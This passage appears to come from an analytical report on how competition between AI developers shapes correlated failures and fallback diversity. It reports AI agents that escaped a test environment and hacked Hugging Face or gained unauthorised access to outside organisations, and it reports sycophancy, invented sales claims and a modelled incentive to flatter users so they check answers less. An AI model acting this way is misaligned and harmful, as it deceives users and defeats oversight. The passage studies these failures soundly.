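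A low guessing rate in either model limits the damage, because the two can't both guess on more questions than the model that guesses less. A hospital whose main model often guesses would benefit from a fallback that usually answers "I don't know", because the difference between the two responses would prompt staff to look further.

In the summer of 2026, two developers had similar failures outside any deliberate comparison of their models. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. Tieman and Markou describe the Hugging Face attack as the work of hundreds of agents that coordinated and rarely refused to take part, which would be an example of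 copies failing together within one company.

The two companies had the same kind of failure, but nobody has established a common cause. Both developers might train agents to be persistent in similar ways, or they might have made separate mistakes in building their test environments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such incidents.

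Two incidents are also too few to estimate a correlation. Estimating one would require knowing how many similar tests each company ran in which the agents stayed inside. Companies that look for and report such incidents will appear to have more of them than companies that don't.

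## Whether different products have different weaknesses

The location models don't rule out products that differ in style but share a weakness. A hospital could buy one AI model that flags every doubt and another that gives brief, firm answers, and then find that both misread the same drug label. Under logit demand, a weakness changes a developer's market share only if buyers notice it and care about it, so the effect of competition on a weakness depends on whether buyers dislike it, like it or don't know about it.

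### Weaknesses that buyers notice and dislike

If hospitals can see that a model gets doses wrong, its developer loses customers until the model improves. The leaderboard scores that Raman and colleagues studied are consistent with this: developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, though apparently not because a rival was stronger there. In Raman and colleagues' model of competition, a developer gains nothing by improving an ability that no category tests, so every developer has the same reason to neglect it.

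Fixing visible errors can raise the error correlation while making buyers better off. The two models in the earlier example each get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, 150 of them in common, which gives a ρ of 0.26. If buyers notice 300 of each model's 350 other errors and the developers fix them, each model is wrong in 200 cases, still with 150 in common, and ρ rises to 0.74. The fallback now corrects only 25 percent of the main model's errors, down from 70 percent. Yet the hospital is no more likely than before to find both models wrong, and its main model makes 300 fewer mistakes.

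This may be one reason the more accurate models in the 2025 studies made more similar mistakes. The correlation would fall instead if buyers mostly noticed the shared errors.

### Flattery, which buyers like

Language models tend to agree with their users and approve of their actions, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which, according to other readers, the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

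In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such preferences can get into a product. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the model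 anyway. It began withdrawing the update within four days.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no race among developers to flatter users more. Such a race would be expected if users always preferred more flattery, because each developer would gain by flattering slightly more than its rivals. The study sent 60 opening messages about economic and social decisions to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

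Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one told to flatter more. This instruction raised the share of supporting arguments from 62 to 77 percent. People found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

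The two sets of experiments are compatible if people like flattery only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with no flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. (The tasks also differed, as one involved arguments with friends and the other involved choosing investments.) In that case, most buyers want similar amounts of flattery, some way above zero. Every developer has a reason to offer about that much, even if it differs from its rivals in price or skill. Someone who changes developer will find the same weakness in the new model, though not necessarily in the same conversations.

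*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed an AI's flattery stopped using AI for emotional matters. Buyers can therefore come to dislike a weakness they once liked, and a developer could win these people over with a blunter model.

Flattering advice can still be better than none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, because it also gave them information. Most of this effect disappeared with the more flattering version, but people's choices were no further apart than without AI.

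### Weaknesses that buyers can't see

Buyers can't punish a weakness they don't know about, and competition can make that weakness worse if it helps to win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and learned from the versions that the audience preferred. El and Zou then measured five kinds of harmful content, and the rate rose in 9 of the 10 combinations of model and content.

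One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer who reads only the pitch can't tell that the model made this up. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

The increases were large in relative terms but mostly small in absolute terms. False product claims stayed below 3 percent for both models. The audience's preferences may not have caused all of the increase. False claims by one version of the Qwen model rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, although its success in selling barely changed. This kind of training may make a model less careful even when that doesn't win customers.

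The exception among the ten cases was the Llama model's disinformation in social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent under one training method. The same method raised the Qwen model's rate from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. This bears on convergence because the same audience had brought two quite different models to similar rates. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and models with similar rates may still make false claims about different events.

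Flattery can also help hide unreliability. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that advertises its AI's reliability in one subject to users who need help in another. The company wants users to believe the AI is just as reliable in their subject, and it gets no direct reward for agreeing with them.

For example, a user might expect the answer to be 100 when the AI's evidence points to 110. An AI as reliable as advertised would give the evidence 90 percent of the weight and answer 109. On this subject the actual AI's evidence warrants only 50 percent, so its honest answer is 105. If the user never checks, the company does best by moving answers further from what users expect, because a larger gap suggests better evidence. It multiplies the honest gap of 5 by √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, which makes the answer 106.7.

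Checking changes the company's incentive because a less reliable AI's answers tend to be further from the truth. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company gains by moving some answers closer to what the user already believes. This flattery reduces checks on subjects where the AI is worse than advertised. The flattery disappears as the AI becomes as good as advertised, and also as its knowledge approaches zero.

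If users checked every answer equally often, the company would lose this reason to flatter them, but it would still exaggerate. Cheng and Reshidi's model describes what would be profitable and isn't evidence that any company trains its AI this way. But if users everywhere check mainly what surprises them, developers have the same incentive to flatter wherever they are on the line.

### Why distant products can fail in the same way

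Developers can often change a model's tone with new instructions without changing the data and training behind its errors. Tieman and Markou draw on a distinction from ecology, where species have functional diversity if they do different jobs, and response diversity if they do the same job but react differently to a drought or a disease. A note-writing tool and a triage tool have functional diversity, but a hospital that wants a fallback for either one needs response diversity.

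Their results also suggest that a difference buyers can see may be the wrong one to look for. After they controlled for differences in wording and structure, a larger difference in meaning between two models' answers did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. The two measures are closely related, so their effects are hard to separate.

Several causes of shared weaknesses don't depend on position:

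- **Overlapping data.** Models that learn from the same false statement may repeat it, whatever their style. In Bommasani and colleagues' tests, sharing training records generally made models fail the same people more often.
- **Common training methods.** Cheng and Reshidi note that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with the user. Companies that never share data or code could therefore all teach their models to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of flattery at all 17 companies is consistent with this, though it doesn't isolate the cause.
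- **Training on other models' outputs.** Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), whose *Subliminal Learning* El and Zou cite, found that a model can pass on traits through hidden signals in the data it generates. A preference for owls, for instance, passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. They didn't find this effect when the two models had different bases, so it is a weaker explanation for similarities between unrelated developers. Copying visible mistakes doesn't have that limit.
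- **Shared base models.** Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, though many may have few users. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face comparison linked a shared base architecture to more matching errors, although the CLIP experiment showed that a shared base can also reduce them.
- **Shared cloud services.** On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A hospital that reached both models through Cloudflare could have lost its fallback along with its main model, even if the two never gave the same wrong answer.

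A buyer can deal with some shared weaknesses more easily than others. Running a fallback model on separate servers protects against a cloud outage but not against a false fact that both models learned.

### Choice noise works in two directions

To see how market shares and shared weaknesses combine, let developer i have a share s_i of users, and let X_i be 1 when its model fails and 0 when it works. The share of users affected is the sum of s_iX_i. If every model fails with probability q and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of that share is

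q(1 − q)[Σ_i s_i² + ρ Σ_(i≠j) s_i s_j]

The first sum is H, and the second is 1 − H because all the shares add up to 1. The variance is therefore

q(1 − q)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

The bracket is 1 divided by the effective number of developers, so it equals 1 when a single developer has the whole market. For five equal developers with ρ = 0.6, it equals 0.68, so the market still has 68 percent of the variance it would have with a single developer.

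High choice noise tends to lower H because it spreads users more evenly between better and worse models and lets more developers cover their fixed costs. But when noise is above about t/4, two developers who set prices can both stay at the centre, which raises ρ if similar products share more weaknesses.

Either effect can be larger. Suppose low noise leaves two equal developers far apart, with ρ = 0.4, and high noise supports five equal developers at the centre, with ρ = 0.7. The bracket is 0.70 with two developers and 0.76 with five, so the share of users affected swings more in the market with five. If ρ were 0.6 for the two distant developers, their bracket would be 0.80 and the market with five would have smaller swings.

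Joint failure can be calculated in the same way. The following example is illustrative, because nobody has measured how ρ changes with distance along such a line. Two developers choose positions and then prices, with t = 1 and q = 0.05. The correlation between their failures is

ρ = 0.4 + 0.3(1 − distance)

The 0.4 comes from causes such as common data, and the rest depends on how close the products are. With μ near zero, the developers move to opposite ends and ρ is 0.4. Both models then fail with probability

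0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.15 percent

With μ = 0.3, the two developers can share the centre in equilibrium, where ρ is 0.7 and both models fail 3.58 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for independent models. This assumes that the developers start together, because opposite ends are also an equilibrium at this level of noise.

Convergence therefore makes joint failure about two-thirds more common. At the centre, the joint failure rate is 3.33 percentage points higher than it would be if failures were independent. But 1.90 of those points come from the part of ρ that doesn't depend on position, so moving the products apart can't remove them.

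The balance changes if position matters more. Each row of this table has the same ρ of 0.7 at the centre:

| Part of ρ unrelated to position | Part that disappears at opposite ends | Both fail, opposite ends | Both fail, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.10% | 3.58% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.15% | 3.58% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.73% | 3.58% |

In the last row, most of the excess at the centre comes from position, and convergence makes joint failure almost five times as common. The measured correlations look more like the first row, since choosing a model from a different developer or family lowered ρ by 0.1 or less. But two developers can have similar products, so that comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of distance.

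A distant product may also be a worse fallback because its developer designed it for somebody else. In the middle row, suppose the main model fails on 5 percent of the hospital's cases. If the fallback from the other end fails on about 13 percent, the two fail together as often as two similar models at the centre would.

If prices are fixed, as they are for free chatbots, two developers both choose the centre at any positive μ, even when noise is low. In this example, their models both fail 3.58 percent of the time.

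### Nobody pays for the independence

In the logit formula, a buyer chooses one product according to what that product offers. Whether two products fail independently depends on both of them, so a developer can't include that independence in its own u_i. A hospital that buys both products benefits from the independence, but the developer who creates that benefit may not be paid for it.

Suppose both developers are at the centre in the example with ρ = 0.7, and the hospital has 10,000 cases a year and loses $1,000 each time both models fail. If developer A moves to one end, the distance between them becomes 0.5 and ρ falls to 0.55. The hospital then has about 71 fewer joint failures a year and saves about $71,000. A alone pays for the move, but the move makes B's model more useful as a backup by the same amount as A's. B could raise its price too, so A can't count on collecting the full saving.

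Other people benefit without buying from A. If one hospital's systems fail while its neighbour's keep working, the neighbour can take some of its patients. The same problem arose with the department that switched software and saved the other nine departments as much time as it saved itself.

Charging by the token further reduces the reward. If staff use the fallback only when they notice that the main model has failed, the fallback's developer gets at most about one-twentieth of the main model's traffic when q is 5 percent. To catch errors that staff don't notice, the hospital would have to run both models on every case, which could double its bill. The hospital would also have to test the models together before buying.

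Developers may even gain from making a fallback harder to use. Xu and colleagues consider a developer that can publish tools and technical information to make its model cheaper to adapt, though some of that material does the same for a rival's model. In some conditions, the developer keeps its customer by publishing less and charging a high fee. This is harder when the customer can carry its experience over to another model.

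A large buyer can reduce the risk that its models fail together. If a hospital keeps its test cases, patient data tools and instructions in a form that works with any model, it can try a second model with little extra work. It can also choose a pair by testing whether the models make the same errors, instead of relying on their coming from different suppliers. But it will spend only as much as the protection is worth to the hospital itself, and the models on sale may all share the weakness it wants to avoid.

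### Insurers and regulators

An insurer has a stronger reason to care about shared failures, because it pays for many buyers' losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 5 percent chance of a claim in a given year. It expects 50 claims whether or not the claims are correlated. But the standard deviation rises from about 7 claims if they are independent to about 169 if the correlation between every pair of hospitals is 0.6, so the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

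It could charge for this. If a developer serves a share s of the insured hospitals, and its customers all fail together, each customer adds to the variance of total claims in proportion to

s + ρ(1 − s)

Suppose two developers serve 80 and 20 percent of hospitals. If the correlation between their products' failures, ρ, is 0, each customer of the larger developer adds four times as much risk as a customer of the smaller one. A discount for choosing the smaller developer would reward hospitals for spreading out. If ρ is 0.6, the added risks are 0.92 and 0.68, so each customer of the larger developer adds only about a third more. The discount should then be much smaller, because switching reduces risk by less.

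To set such prices, insurers would need to know how often different developers' models cause losses together, and data on exam answers is a poor substitute for data on claims. Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Financial regulators have concentrated on monitoring suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about dependence on a few suppliers and about similar models leading firms to make similar trades. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts and puts critical suppliers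 under direct oversight. These registers can show that two banks rely on the same cloud company, but detecting that two separately trained models misread the same kind of loan application would require testing them on the same cases.

### When competing biases cancel out

A more optimistic argument is that users can do well even if every model has the wrong goals, provided the goals are wrong in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem supporting this. One of its examples is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies.

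In a version with two drugs, each company's model has a payoff equal to the patient's benefit, plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The doctor prescribes exactly one of the two, so the models' average payoff is the patient's benefit plus half the bonus. That half is the same whichever drug the doctor chooses, so on average the models' goals match the doctor's.

Now suppose both models steer the doctor toward drug A for a patient who would do better on drug B. The model sponsored by B's maker would gain by giving the doctor the facts, so this can't be an equilibrium. More generally, no model in equilibrium gains by switching to a perfectly aligned model's answers. If the switch has the same result whichever model makes it, averaging the models' payoffs shows that the doctor wouldn't gain either, so the doctor must already do as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

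If some weighted average of the models' goals is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant, the user loses at most 2ε, even without knowing the weights. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who evaluates all the models and then picks one, as a hospital might before signing a contract.

They also tested whether such averages exist. They wrote 100 variations of an instruction for judging ethical scenarios and compared the resulting scores with those from the original instruction. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less error than the best single variation. All the variations came from one language model, so this is weak evidence about rival developers. However, weighted combinations also did better in a separate comparison using nine models and human survey answers.

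The theorem gives buyers a reason to want developers with different goals, but those differences don't remove the weaknesses that developers share. Suppose every model gains an extra 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, when users do what they already wanted to do. Every weighted average of the models' goals then includes the same 0.2. Subtracting a constant of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.1 in either direction, so ε is 0.1 and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2. Adding more models with the same bias wouldn't improve the guarantee.

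All the models in the theorem also have the same information, and the user knows how each one responds to it. The guarantee is relative to the best result that this information allows. If every model lacks the same fact about a drug, competition can't supply it. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that the users in their theorem draw conclusions and choose actions better than real people could.

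### Similar models can share fixes

One advantage of shared weaknesses is that a developer who finds a flaw in its own model can tell others where to look. Suppose each developer working alone takes ten months on average to find a flaw, and its chance of finding it in the next month is the same however long it has been looking. If two developers' models have different flaws, each developer's customers are exposed for ten months on average. If the models have the same flaw and the first developer to find it tells the other at once, both sets of customers are exposed for five months on average.

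During those five months, however, neither model is a good fallback for the other. A hospital that can use both might prefer models with different flaws, even if those flaws last longer, while one that can afford only one model would prefer the shared flaw because it is fixed sooner. If the developers keep their discoveries secret, a shared flaw is fixed no sooner than separate ones.

Developers also have to want to make the fix. In May 2025, OpenAI explained the flattering update and said that users' ratings had probably contributed to it. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant decline in flattery across models released since 2024. OpenAI had withdrawn an unusually flattering version, but customers still liked the usual amount of flattery.

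Attackers can share discoveries too. A method that makes one model reveal patient records may work on every model with the same flaw, and an attacker may find it before any of the developers do.
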